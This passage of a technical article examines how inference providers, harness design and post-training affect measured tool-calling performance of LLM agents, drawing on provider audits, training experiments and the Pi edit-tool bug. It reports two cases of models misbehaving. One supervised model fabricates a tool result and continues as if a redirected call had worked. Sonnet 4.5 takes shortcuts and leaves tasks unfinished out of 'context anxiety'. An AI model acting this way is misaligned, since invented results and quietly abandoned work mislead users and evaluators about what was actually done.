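A provider can also cap a response below the length it advertises. Epoch AI found three providers that did this, and others that returned empty or cut-off responses before reaching any cap. In the log, these faults can appear as a response that stopped at its length limit or as an unfinished call. Models that reason at length are affected most. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, needs more than 32,000 tokens for a test of graduate-level science questions, and some providers allow fewer.

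Reduced precision does not show up in the log. To save memory, providers may store a model's weights, or its working memory of the conversation, in 8 or 4 bits per number instead of 16. SGLang's *Kimi K2.6* guide says that its default setup for AMD chips stores the working memory in 8 bits, which slightly reduces accuracy. Calls can remain well formed while the answers get slightly worse. Moonshot tests providers with competition mathematics because some damage shows up only in long answers.

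Even at equal precision, engines round in a different order, which can change a token and everything after it. After Pape and colleagues corrected the hidden defaults, single optimisations still raised or lowered scores by up to 3.5 points. Shifts of this size matter mainly when models score close together. On the science questions, Qwen3 4B scored 2.5 points higher than the small DeepSeek model on the reference software, but half a point lower on another engine.

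Reduced precision is hard to prove from outside the provider. *DiFR* (2025) compared public providers of Llama 3.1 8B with a local 16-bit copy and found that some diverged from it much more than others, but a different chat template can also cause divergence.

Outages are easier to spot if the provider reports them properly. Li, He and colleagues found that some providers returned a success code with a response body that was empty or contained an error message. A harness may record either as an empty answer from the model. Rate limits affect whichever model is in demand. In Epoch AI's test, they mostly affected GLM-4.6, and the affected providers' scores fell substantially because Epoch AI counted unresolved errors as wrong answers.

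### One model from many providers

Moonshot measures how these faults add up. For Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, the company sends 4,000 requests to each provider of Kimi K2 and compares the responses with those from its own interface. One measure is the share of calls that match the schema. The other, trigger similarity, tests whether the provider's copy calls tools on the same requests. If *P* is the share of the provider's calls that the reference also made, and *R* the share of the reference's calls that the provider also made, then the similarity is

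*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Some results from 15 November 2025, for two releases:

| Provider or engine | K2 0905: calls | Match schema | Trigger similarity | K2 Thinking: match schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,274 | 100% | reference | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,453 | 100% | at least 80% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 100% | at least 80% | 86.9% |
| vLLM | 1,325 | 76.0% | at least 80% | 87.2% |
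| Together | 1,266 | 72.0% | at least 80% | 84.6% |
| Groq | 1,042 | 100% | 69.5% | not listed |
| Nebius | 644 | 84.5% | 50.6% | not listed |

When Moonshot compared repeated runs of K2 0905 on its own interface, the similarity was only about 84%, because the model's choices vary by chance. The company therefore accepts any similarity above 80%. Kimi made half as many calls through Nebius as through Moonshot, and a tester would have blamed the model for the missing calls. DeepInfra's results also show that a provider's record with one release is a poor guide to how it will handle the next.

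The perfect score on Moonshot's interface depends on strict decoding, which Moonshot's servers use to prevent invalid tool calls. The vLLM setup lacked it and still recorded 318 invalid calls after the template repairs, including calls to tools that had appeared earlier in the conversation but were no longer available. Its 76% score therefore reflects the model's own errors when strict decoding is absent. Five other deployments of K2 0905 scored between 72% and 73%, probably for the same reason.

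### A defect that hid half of a result

Providers of closed models have faults too. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models, three of them Claude releases, in three harnesses on a benchmark for general assistants to measure how much the harness changes a score. The harness removed older tool calls to save space, which could remove a web page's address from the conversation. During the study, Anthropic's interface began to return a new error code when Claude tried to fetch a page whose address had been removed this way.

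Anthropic's client library had a fixed list of error codes that didn't include the new one. The library couldn't parse the response, so the harness sent the malformed record back with its next request. The interface rejected that request, and the run ended. Starace added the new code to the library before the third round of attempts. This stopped the crash, but the fetch error itself still ended runs. In all, 314 runs failed this way, and none was repeated cleanly.

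All 314 were Claude runs in the two harnesses that plan before acting. The third harness, a plain loop, used a different browsing tool. For Claude Opus 4.7 the effect was this:

| Questions and treatment of the 314 runs | Plain loop | Planner, actor and rater | Planner and executor | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, counted as wrong | 55.8% | 69.8% | 65.5% | 14 |
| Level 2, removed | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
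| Level 1, counted as wrong | 83.0% | 76.1% | 70.4% | 13 |
| Level 1, removed | 83.0% | 80.7% | 83.6% | 3 |

On the harder Level 2 questions, the defect lowered the scores of the two better harnesses, which hid half of the gap. On Level 1, where the three harnesses were about equal, it created most of the measured gap. It also changed the order of the models. In the harness with a planner, actor and rater, Opus ranked below GPT-5.5 (77.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (75.2%) on Level 2 when the faulty runs counted as wrong, but above both when Starace removed those runs.

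Removing runs can also introduce bias. The defect affected runs that had already fetched pages and filled their context, so hard questions may be overrepresented among the lost runs. If all the lost Level 2 runs would have failed anyway, the gap for Opus is 14 points, and if all would have succeeded, it is 31. 28 points is a better estimate than 14, but only repeating the runs could have shown the actual gap.

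### A procedure for checking the path

1. **Record test conversations.** Include several calls in one response, a call with no text beside it, earlier reasoning, and an argument that contains marker-like text. Each of these has exposed a fault described above or could do so.

2. **Replay them on both paths.** Send every conversation twice through the developer's own interface and once through the test path, with the same sampling settings. The two reference runs show how much responses differ by chance. EvalScope's *k2 verifier* automates such a replay for Kimi K2.

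3. **Compare raw outputs before scores.** Look at whether the model made a call, whether the call matches the schema, why the response stopped, and whether any call was left in the text. For an open-weight model, compare the exact prompt tokens as well. If the paths differ, check for strict decoding, then try template and parser together as well as separately.

4. **Pin the provider and precision.** Pape and colleagues recommend that testers who host a model report the engine and its version, the exact weights, the precision, the template and the sampling settings. For a hosted model, record the provider, the model identifier and the date, and turn off automatic switching between providers. The provider may still change the build behind the name, so repeat the replay during a long test and alternate between models instead of running them one after another.

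5. **Rerun infrastructure failures, but never wrong answers.** Starace's script followed this rule for 1,446 requests that Anthropic refused when the prepaid credit ran out. A second try after a wrong answer would lift a model that solves 60% of tasks to 84% (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6). Decide beforehand what counts as infrastructure, because a model that repeats itself until the time limit can look like an outage.

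6. **Report exclusions by model, harness and cause.** Of Starace's 6,255 planned runs, 348 didn't finish: 314 through the defect, 15 through a content filter, 13 because the prompt grew too long and 6 through a limit on PDF pages. All 348 were Claude runs. Give the score with such runs counted as wrong and with them removed, so that readers can see whether the ranking depends on the choice.

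## How training ties a model to particular tools and formats

If two models make different errors with the same tools, and a tester has found no fault in the serving path, the most likely cause is post-training. In this stage, a developer trains a text-predicting model to follow requests and use tools. The training uses a harness with its own tool names, argument formats and way of ending a run, and the model learns these along with the task.

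Developers use two main methods. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce recorded runs token by token. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks itself, and training makes the tokens of its better attempts more likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, has the model attempt one task several times and gives each attempt an advantage

*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *R* is the attempt's reward, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 10 and the rest earn nothing, the advantage is about 1.7 for the successes and −0.6 for the failures. GRPO applies this number to every token that the model wrote in the attempt. After a successful file edit, training therefore strengthens the correct repair, but also the name of the edit tool, the layout of its arguments and the sentence that ended the run. The reward doesn't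 separate what would work anywhere from what only this harness accepts.

### The same tasks with renamed and regrouped tools

The most controlled evidence comes from Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents*. They used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as cleaning a knife and putting it in a drawer, and turned its actions into 13 tools. A completed task earned the model a reward of 10, and each invalid action cost it 0.1. They trained two small Qwen2.5 models with one tool schema and tested them on 274 other tasks with three:

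| Schema | Tools | Call for walking to a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Original (used in training) | 13 | `Go(receptacle="drawer 1")` |
| Renamed | 13 | `NavigateTo(destination="drawer 1")` |
| Regrouped | 5 | `ReceptacleControl(action="navigate_to", target="drawer 1")` |

All three schemas allow the same actions, and the prompt always described the one in use. A call in the wrong schema returned the message "Invalid tool format".

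Kim and colleagues also varied how much help the harness gave. The plain harness had one line of description per tool. The second harness added a list, at every step, of the tools that would work at that moment. The detailed harness added long tool descriptions and the object that the agent was carrying. They trained with GRPO and with GiGPO, a variant that also credits individual steps, and tested each model in the harness it had trained in. The 7-billion-parameter model solved these percentages of the tasks:

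| Harness | Training | Original | Renamed | Regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | None | 7.4 | 7.9 | 13.5 |
| Plain | GRPO | 55.6 | 54.3 | 2.7 |
| Plain | GiGPO | 81.0 | 74.9 | 33.2 |
| With tool list | None | 16.1 | 30.3 | 26.6 |
| With tool list | GRPO | 76.2 | 78.2 | 63.6 |
| With tool list | GiGPO | 83.0 | 83.0 | 37.8 |
| Detailed | None | 29.0 | 26.3 | 35.8 |
| Detailed | GRPO | 77.9 | 74.8 | 53.0 |
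| Detailed | GiGPO | 86.9 | 82.5 | 69.6 |

New names did little harm to this model, but the 3-billion-parameter model fell from 56.0% to 19.7% with them after GRPO training in the plain harness. Regrouping the tools hurt every trained model. The untrained model did better with the regrouped schema than with the original in all three harnesses, so the regrouped schema isn't harder in itself.

After GiGPO training in the plain harness, 81.2% of the model's calls with the regrouped tools had an invalid format. A typical one was `GoTo("countertop 1")`, which belongs to none of the three schemas. The model seems to have learned that each action has its own tool, and to have kept to that pattern even when it got the name wrong. After training in the detailed harness, 95.7% of its calls had a valid format, though about a third of those were for actions that were impossible at that moment.

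In five of the six trained cases in the table, the model still did better with the regrouped tools than it had before training, so what it learned usually carried over in part. The exception is GRPO in the plain harness, where the model did worse with the regrouped tools than it had before training.

Training can also stop a model from benefiting from a better harness. Moving the untrained 7-billion-parameter model from the plain to the detailed harness raised its success rate from 7.4% to 29.0%. After GRPO training in the plain harness, the model scored 55.6% in that harness and 55.4% in the detailed one, while a version trained in the detailed harness reached 77.9%. Short retraining helps somewhat. The smaller model, trained with GiGPO in the plain harness, scored 67.6% in the detailed one. Another 100 training steps in the detailed harness, a fifth of the original number, raised its score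 to 75.9%, compared with 82.1% for a model trained in that harness throughout.

Kim and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced one general clicking tool with five specialised ones in a simulated web shop. The smaller model's success rate fell from 54.7% to 33.5% when it had been trained with GiGPO in the less informative harness, but only from 65.3% to 61.9% when it had been trained in the more informative one.

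### Moving a trained coding model to another harness

Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, looked for the same effect in programming. They compared four open coding models, and the two models these were trained from, in four harnesses. The scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair tasks from real software projects:

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
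|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, starting model | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius-30B | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, starting model | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego-32B | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| SERA-32B | 54.2 | 33.4 | 35.8 | 26.4 |
| Nex-N1-32B | 50.5 | 50.8 | 26.2 | 15.6 |

The Nebius model was trained on runs in OpenHands. It scores 49.7% in that harness but only 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a minimal harness that offers only a command line. Thangarajah and colleagues attribute this 29-point drop to training, but the drop overstates the effect of training. The starting model also loses 11 points between the same two harnesses. In addition, the 49.7% is a published score and the 20.4% comes from their own run, so the two runs may differ in other settings.

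A fairer comparison is how much training added in each harness. Training added 24.5 points to the Nebius model's score in OpenHands, 19.2 in Claude Code, 8.2 in OpenCode and 6.4 in mini-swe-agent, so about three quarters of the gain disappeared in the harness least like OpenHands. But SWE-Lego, which was also trained in OpenHands, gained more in mini-swe-agent (29.6 points) than in OpenHands (23.6). Its 8.4% in OpenCode comes from a parser that couldn't read its calls, so that score is weak evidence of the model's skill at repair.

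Thangarajah and colleagues suspect that the models learned OpenHands' planning habits, such as when to stop exploring and start editing. When they asked two of the models to write a plan first, scores rose by about two points in Claude Code and OpenCode. This gives some support to their explanation but leaves most of the gap unexplained.

How a model has learned to finish a task may also matter. *CoTrace* (2026) describes a project that developed a model and its harness together. On a smaller set of repair tasks, a version after supervised training solved 24.7% in mini-swe-agent and 35.0% in its own harness. Runs that ended without a proposed change fell from 155 to 64. The weights were identical, so the harness made the difference. But the project's other two versions also did better in their own harnesses, so part of the gain may reflect better software.

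Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Polar*, turned the experiment around. They took one small model, Qwen3.5-4B, and trained it separately in four harnesses on the same 293 tasks, then tested each version on SWE-bench Verified in the harness it had trained in:

| Harness | Before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
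| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

Qwen Code comes from the model's own developer, and the model was already familiar with it. Training on the same 293 tasks added 22.6 points in Codex, where the model started close to zero, but only 0.6 points in Qwen Code. Most of the gain in Codex must therefore have come from learning to work with Codex, not from learning to program better. Xu and colleagues think that unfamiliar tool schemas had held the model back, but they didn't test this separately from Codex's other features, such as how it manages the conversation history. Their software also translated Codex's requests for the Qwen model, which may have caused faults.

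Familiarity can't explain all the results in the table. Before training, the model did equally well in Pi and Qwen Code, but it gained ten times as much in Pi. Even after training in Codex, it scored lower there than the untrained model did in any of the other three.

### Copying recorded runs or learning by trial

The training method affects how closely a model becomes tied to its tools. In *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on simulated map searches and calculations, once with supervised training and once with GRPO, using similar amounts of compute. They then changed the tools in ways neither version had seen.

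In one test, a tool kept its familiar name, but its description now forbade its use. In another, a tool replied that it was obsolete and named a replacement. In a third, the order of two tools was reversed, so that the model needed the second tool's output before it could call the first. The table gives the change in accuracy from the unaltered tasks, in points:

| Model | Familiar name, use forbidden | Redirected to another tool | Tool order reversed |
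|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −29.8 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| After supervised training | −50.4 | −45.3 | −28.0 |
| Supervised, with altered examples added | −4.1 | −5.3 | −9.8 |

The supervised model often treated the redirection as if the call had succeeded, made up a result and continued with its original plan. Its training examples contained only calls that worked. Part of the difference between the first two rows may be due to the supervised model starting from near-perfect accuracy, so its accuracy had further to fall. The third row is better evidence for the training explanation, because most of the damage disappeared when Lv and colleagues added training examples with renamed tools, failed calls and unsolvable tasks.

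The version trained with GRPO handled misleading names better and switched tools when told to. It had made errors during training and had received less reward when it ignored an error message. But it also failed badly when the tool order was reversed. Both versions handled simple format changes, such as a parameter key changing from `arguments` to `args`.

*Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports a similar weakness in supervised training. In a harness it hadn't trained in, a supervised 30-billion-parameter model submitted a valid entry for only 17.7% of machine-learning tasks, compared with 83.9% for a model trained with the paper's own method, SandMLE. But reinforcement learning doesn't prevent this problem by itself, since GRPO also produced the 2.7% result in the household tasks.

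### Training in many harnesses

If practice in one harness causes the tie, practice in several should loosen it. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, tested this directly. They made three versions each of the system prompt, the tool interface, the tool feedback, the handling of history and the workflow, which can be combined into 243 harnesses. They trained Qwen3 models with the same number of steps in either one harness or 18, then tested them in 18 other combinations and in Claude Code. After GRPO training, the average scores on ClawGym-Bench, a set of general office and file tasks, were:

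| Model and training | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 18.1 | 33.9 |
| Trained in one harness | 37.3 | 39.0 |
| Trained in 18 harnesses | 52.8 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| Trained in one harness | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| Trained in 18 harnesses | 58.6 | 49.6 |

Claude Code is a harder test than the unseen combinations, which reuse parts from the models' training. Training in a variety of harnesses helped there too, by 6.4 points for the smaller model and 3.6 for the larger. On a set of harder professional tasks in Claude Code, training in one harness lowered the smaller model's score from 6.8 to 5.8, while training in 18 raised it to 14.8.

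Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026) got a much weaker result in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*. They trained Qwen3-8B on recorded runs from four coding harnesses. Its average score in those four rose by less than one point, and they found no clear change in a fifth, unseen harness. The model solved only about 6% of tasks to begin with and trained on just 183 tasks, so there was little new skill to carry over. The choice of harness affected scores more than the training did, with averages ranging from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands. It also had far more influence on how often the model searched, edited and ran tests. Much of what looks like a model's working style may therefore come from its harness.

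In Thangarajah's table, Nex-N1 did as well in Claude Code as in OpenHands, but its score fell by about half in OpenCode and by more than two thirds in mini-swe-agent, even though it had been trained on runs in many formats.

Some developers of large models now also vary the harness during training. Le and colleagues list Kimi K3 among the models trained this way. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the developer's own report, describes the DeepSeek model's performance as robust across eight configurations of six harness families. Varying the harness doesn't remove every habit, however. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Li, Zhou and colleagues found 48 runs in which Kimi K3 kept sending OpenHands an edit call without the required content, until the harness ended the run.

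### What happens inside a model when it decides to call

In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) looked at a model's internal state, whereas the experiments described so far compare scores. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, opens every tool call with a special marker, so the first token of its response shows whether it is calling a tool. They wrote 500 pairs of programming requests, and the two requests in each pair differ only in the verb. The model calls a tool when the verb is "write" or similar, and answers in text when it is "discuss" or similar.

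A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Gong and colleagues copied these numbers from a "write" prompt into the matching "discuss" prompt, one layer at a time. At layer 24, copying the numbers at the last position of the prompt was enough to produce a tool call every time. They then averaged the difference between the two states over 300 pairs:

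*v* = (1/300) Σ*ᵢ* (*h*ᵢ,write − *h*ᵢ,discuss),

where *h* is the list of numbers at that point. Adding *v* to a "discuss" prompt made the model call a tool, and subtracting it from a "write" prompt stopped the call. The same *v* also worked in long customer-service conversations with dozens of tools, though less reliably. Adding it turned 70% of text replies into calls, and subtracting it stopped about 37% of calls. A random list of the same size changed at most 1.5% of decisions.

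The link with training formats comes from another test, in which they removed parts of the prompt. The format template here is the text that shows the model how to write a call. The table gives the average probability that the model starts a call:

| Parts of the prompt | Neutral request | Request to analyse |
|---|---|---|
| Role instructions, tool schema and format template | 84.9% | 0.4% |
| Without the format template | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
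| Without the tool schema | 95.2% | 41.1% |
| Format template only | 100% | 99.5% |

Qwen3-8B nearly always starts a tool call when the prompt contains the format template, even if the prompt describes no tool, and almost never does so without the template. The schema and the wording of the request then reduce this tendency. Words like "discuss" activate features inside the model that suppress the call. When Gong and colleagues switched off the five strongest of these features, out of about 655,000 in total, the model called a tool on a quarter of the requests that asked it to analyse something.

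They found a similar mechanism in seven models from the Qwen, Mistral and Granite families, but its location and strength varied. On new kinds of task, adding or subtracting the difference changed 43% of decisions in Granite and at least 88% in the others. The same change to a harness's instructions could therefore make one model skip calls and leave another unaffected.

The study's results fit the training explanation, since a model would be unlikely to react so strongly to one piece of notation unless it had been trained on it. But the study doesn't compare a model before and after training, so it can't show when the reaction arose. It also covers only the decision to call a tool, not invented arguments or wrong values.

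### Weak instruction-following as a rival explanation

A simpler explanation for all these errors may be that weak models don't follow the prompt's description of the tools as well as good models do, whatever harness they were trained in. Some of the evidence supports this. Nearly all the controlled experiments used small models, which are worse at following long instructions. In the household tasks, the larger commercial model GPT-5 Mini improved from 28.1% in the plain harness to 68.3% in the detailed one without any extra training, a bigger gain than either Qwen model made. Qwen3-32B lost almost three quarters of its score in mini-swe-agent before anyone had trained it in OpenHands.

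But a general weakness can't explain why the same model's score on the regrouped household tools fell from 13.5% to 2.7% after training. The model was still reading the tool descriptions, because it scored 54.3% with names it had never seen in training. It failed when the tools were organised differently. Training is clearly the better explanation for errors like these.

The two explanations also overlap. A model that calls a familiar tool when its instructions forbid it is following instructions badly, and supervised training made this more common in the map and calculation tasks. So one developer's model may be worse at following tool descriptions because of how the developer trained it.

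A tester can distinguish weak instruction following from attachment to one format by giving a model the same tasks with several schemas that are equally complex and equally well explained. A model that is weak at following instructions should make errors at a similar rate with all of them. A model tied to one format should do well with some schemas and badly with others, and it should tend to repeat the same errors, such as adding the same extra field or omitting the same argument. Equal complexity matters because a nested list of edits is harder to write than three plain arguments, even for a model that isn't tied to any format.

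### How far this applies to closed models

All the direct evidence so far comes from open models, mostly with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Kim and colleagues limit their conclusions to small and medium open models trained for narrow tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the environments in which they train Claude and GPT, so any account of how training shaped those models' behavior is an inference.

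In OpenAI's Codex, the model edits a file by writing a patch, a block of text that marks the lines to remove and add. The edit tool in Anthropic's Claude Code takes the exact text to replace and the new text. Each model family has probably been trained on the format its developer's product uses, which could explain why recent Claude releases add made-up fields when they call Pi's edit tool.

If training tied models strongly to their developers' tools, each model should do best in its developer's harness. Li and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in their developers' harnesses and in four others, on three benchmarks. Claude did best in Claude Code on two benchmarks, by 3.5 and 1.1 points, but on the third it scored 7.9 points higher in OpenHands than in Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra never did best in Codex, which trailed the best alternative by 2 to 5 points. These results show that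 a closed model doesn't always do best in its developer's harness. They don't rule out a tie, because a familiar harness can still have worse timeouts or handle history worse.

A consistent habit can also have a cause other than training. In *LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026), which tests agents on tasks with growing amounts of data, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 called tools more often than the other five models. Zeng and colleagues attribute this mainly to the two models' short context windows, which cut off earlier results and force the models to fetch them again. That can't be the whole reason, since GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2.1 have the same 200,000-token window as Claude but called tools less often. Still, a tester who wants to attribute the extra calls to Claude's training would first have to repeat the tasks with data that fits easily into every model's window.

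## Testing a new release of a model in an existing agent

A model's trained habits become a problem when a developer replaces one release with the next in an agent that already works, because the agent's prompts, tools and limits were usually developed with the old release. If the new release does worse, it may be less able, or it may write its calls in a way that the harness rejects. If someone also updated the harness that week, the update may be the cause instead.

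### Invented fields in Pi's edit tool

The clearest case dates from July 2026, when Ronacher spent two days tracing a bug report about Pi. Two Claude releases, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, sometimes failed Pi's schema check when they edited a file. In the invoice edit, a valid entry in the list of edits has only the fields `oldText` and `newText`. An invalid one, with a field that Ronacher saw in the logs, looks like this:

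```json
{
  "oldText": "total = price * quantity",
  "newText": "total = price * quantity * (1 + tax_rate)",
  "requireUnique": true
}
```

The invented names varied from call to call and included `type`, `notes`, `matchCase` and `oldText2`. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the byte, so the model had worked out the right edit and then made the call invalid at the very end.

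A fresh request to edit a file never triggered the error. Ronacher could reproduce it only by continuing transcripts from another user, Petr Baudis, in which the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and then written an edit of several lines. Opus 4.8 failed about 20% of the time when it continued Baudis's session. Removing the earlier reasoning from the history halved that rate, and strict decoding eliminated the failures.

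The 20% comes from a session that Ronacher noticed because it failed, so it isn't the general rate for Opus 4.8. It may not be an isolated case, though. One Hacker News user, who runs another agent on Pi's software, estimated that Claude Fable failed on one edit in five or six.

Ronacher didn't see the error in any older Claude release, but he doesn't say how many times he tested them. A release that makes the error in 5% of attempts has a 36% chance of getting through 20 attempts without it (0.95²⁰), so the older releases may also make the error, but less often.

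A change in the harness is an unlikely cause. Pi made the nested list its only form of edit in version 0.63.2, and according to Pi's *News* it added Opus 4.8 much later, in 0.77.0. Pi switched to the nested list because the earlier tool accepted either a single edit or a list, and models kept mixing the two.

The main harm was probably the extra time and tokens. If every attempt has a 20% chance of rejection, an edit takes 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25 attempts on average, and the model has to write out the full text again after each rejection. Three rejections in a row would happen to 0.8% of edits. The real figure could be lower, because the model can see from the error message what was wrong, or higher, because the conversation that caused the first error is still in its context on the second attempt.

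### A harness that repairs errors silently

Ronacher suspects that the habit comes from post-training in Claude Code or something close to it. Claude Code is closed source, but its compressed code is readable, and Ronacher found that it quietly corrects many errors in tool calls. It accepts several names for the same argument, fixes broken character codes and deletes fields that a tool doesn't have. It also runs without strict decoding.

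Deleting the extra field could affect what a model learns in reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at the invoice edit, and all eight succeed, but four contain an extra field. If the harness deletes the field, all eight attempts get the same reward, so none has an advantage and training doesn't discourage the extra field. If instead the harness rejects those four calls and the model corrects them, each rejection might reduce a reward of 10 by 0.1, as in the household experiments. Four attempts then get 10 and four get 9.9. The mean is 9.95 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so GRPO gives the clean attempts an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The 1% penalty produces a strong signal because the rewards don't differ in any other way.

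But silent repair only removes the pressure against extra fields without adding any pressure towards them, since attempts with and without the field earn the same reward. It can explain why models keep adding extra fields, but not why newer releases do it more often.

To explain the increase, Ronacher points to Claude Code's own flat edit tool, which accepts an optional `replace_all` flag besides the old and new text. A model trained on this tool learns that one more field may follow the new text. Pi allows no further field at that point, which the model reaches after closing a string that can run to several hundred tokens. On this account, the model adds a field anyway and makes up a name for it, because it has not learned one for Pi's schema.

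This fits where the errors occur and how much the names vary. Some of the names, such as `requireUnique` and `forceMatchCount`, concern how many matches to replace, as `replace_all` does. The controlled training experiments on open models also make this kind of attachment plausible.

This explanation has weak points, though. The code shows what Anthropic ships to users, not what it trains with, and the repairs may be Anthropic's response to its models' errors instead of their cause. Ronacher's list doesn't include `replace_all`, the obvious name for a model falling back on Claude Code's tool, but does include names that have nothing to do with replacing text, such as `cost` and `children`. Ronacher also recalls that Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to unfamiliar edit tools, when Claude Code had already been out for months. For the explanation to hold, something in the training would have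 to have changed between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8.

Other explanations fit the same data. Writing JSON with long escaped text inside a parameter is hard, and Anthropic may have changed the hidden format of its calls in a way that made it harder. If the recorded session already contained rejected calls, the model may have copied its own mistakes. Removing reasoning changes both the content and the length of the history, so its effect is also ambiguous. For Sonnet 5, incorrect reasoning settings are another possible cause, since Pi had to correct the ones it sent for that release. Strict decoding would have removed the extra field whatever the cause, so it can't show which explanation is right.

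An experiment that could settle it would train four copies of one model on the same editing tasks and then test all four with Pi's nested tool. The copies differ in the edit tool they practise with and in how the harness treats unknown fields. The two parts of Ronacher's explanation predict different numbers of invented fields:

| Training harness | If silent repair is enough | If attachment to the flat tool is enough |
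|---|---|---|
| Flat tool, unknown fields deleted | Many | Many |
| Flat tool, unknown fields rejected | Few | Many |
| Nested tool, unknown fields deleted | Many | Few |
| Nested tool, unknown fields rejected | Few | Few |

If the errors occur only when both causes are present, only the first copy should make many of them. Only Anthropic could run this experiment on Claude, but anyone with enough computing power could run it on an open model.

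Outsiders can still narrow down the cause of the errors by changing the tool or the conversation history. One test is to add an optional `replace_all` to each entry in Pi's list. If the model expects such a flag, it should use this one and mostly stop inventing names. If the cause is long JSON, the invented names should continue. A second test gives the model a nested tool unrelated to editing, such as one that enters several appointments with long descriptions. Errors there would be evidence against the explanation that the model is used to a particular edit tool. A third test deletes earlier rejected calls from the history, and a fourth replaces the earlier reasoning with neutral text of the same length. Each test should also be run on an older Claude release, with the same conversations and the same number of runs.

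### What Pi changed afterwards

In response to Ronacher's post, Willison (2026) asked whether harnesses like Pi should include several edit tools and use whichever suits the model. Pi's developers kept the nested tool and added strict decoding. They introduced it in version 0.84.2 as an experiment for four built-in tools, including the edit tool. According to Pi's *Changelog*, they made strict decoding the default in version 0.86.0 wherever the model's provider supports it.

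Soon after that, version 0.87.1 added Claude Opus 5.5. Anyone who ran Opus 4.8 in the July version of Pi and Opus 5.5 in the autumn version would see the invented fields disappear, and could easily attribute this to the new model when the harness had caused it.

The fix also doesn't always apply, because Anthropic refuses requests that exceed its limits on strict tools. Releasebot's *Earendil Works Release Notes* (2026), a dated copy of Pi's notes, lists a 12 October change that makes Pi retry a refused request once with strict decoding off for these tools. Two users of the same Pi version can therefore get different rejection rates from the same model because one has installed more tools.

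Pi now silently repairs some calls itself. Version 0.64.0 let a tool rewrite a call's arguments before the schema check, and 0.84.2 began to accept a single edit where the schema requires a list. Both changes are sensible for users, but they hide these errors from a tester who hasn't kept the raw output.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

People confused a model's output format with its ability before tool-calling agents existed. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. One test gave them 50 easy programming problems and asked for only the code. The share of answers that ran directly and passed fell from 52% to 10%, and many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse.

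The June version had started wrapping its code in the markers that chat programs use to display code blocks. The test submitted the whole answer, including the markers, which are not valid Python. In a later version of the paper, the researchers removed the extra text, and the June version passed 70% of the problems while the March version stayed at 52%. So the June version was better at programming but worse at following this instruction about format.

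Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), objected that people had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. They made a similar point about another test, in which GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether numbers were prime had dropped from 97.6% to 2.4%. All the numbers in that test were prime. They also tried numbers that weren't prime and found that neither version could really tell the difference, since the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime".

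Despite the criticism, the 10% reflects a real fall for any company that fed GPT-4's answers straight into a Python interpreter. Its product would have broken in June, and it could have fixed the problem with a line of code that removes the markers. Pi's users were in much the same position with Opus 4.8.

### Agents rebuilt for one release

A new release can change more than the form of a model's tool calls. Cognition, the company behind the programming agent Devin, described one such change in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025). The new model tracked how much of its context window it had used, but tended to underestimate how much was left. When it estimated that little remained, it took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished, even with plenty of room. Cognition called this "context anxiety". One remedy was to enable a million-token window but use only the first 200,000 tokens,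 so that the model would not treat the limit as near.

Anthropic ran into the same behaviour in its own long-running agents, so it made its harness periodically clear the whole context and start again from a written handover. *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) reports that the behaviour was gone when Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.5 into the same harness. The resets were no longer useful, and the company dropped them.

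Testing either release in an unchanged harness would have given misleading results. Sonnet 4.5 would have seemed to give up early in the old Devin. Opus 4.5, in a harness built around Sonnet 4.5, would have been tested with a workaround for a fault it didn't have. The two accounts come from companies describing their own products and are not controlled experiments, but they describe the same behaviour, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to make its own model look bad.

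### Harness releases that change the result

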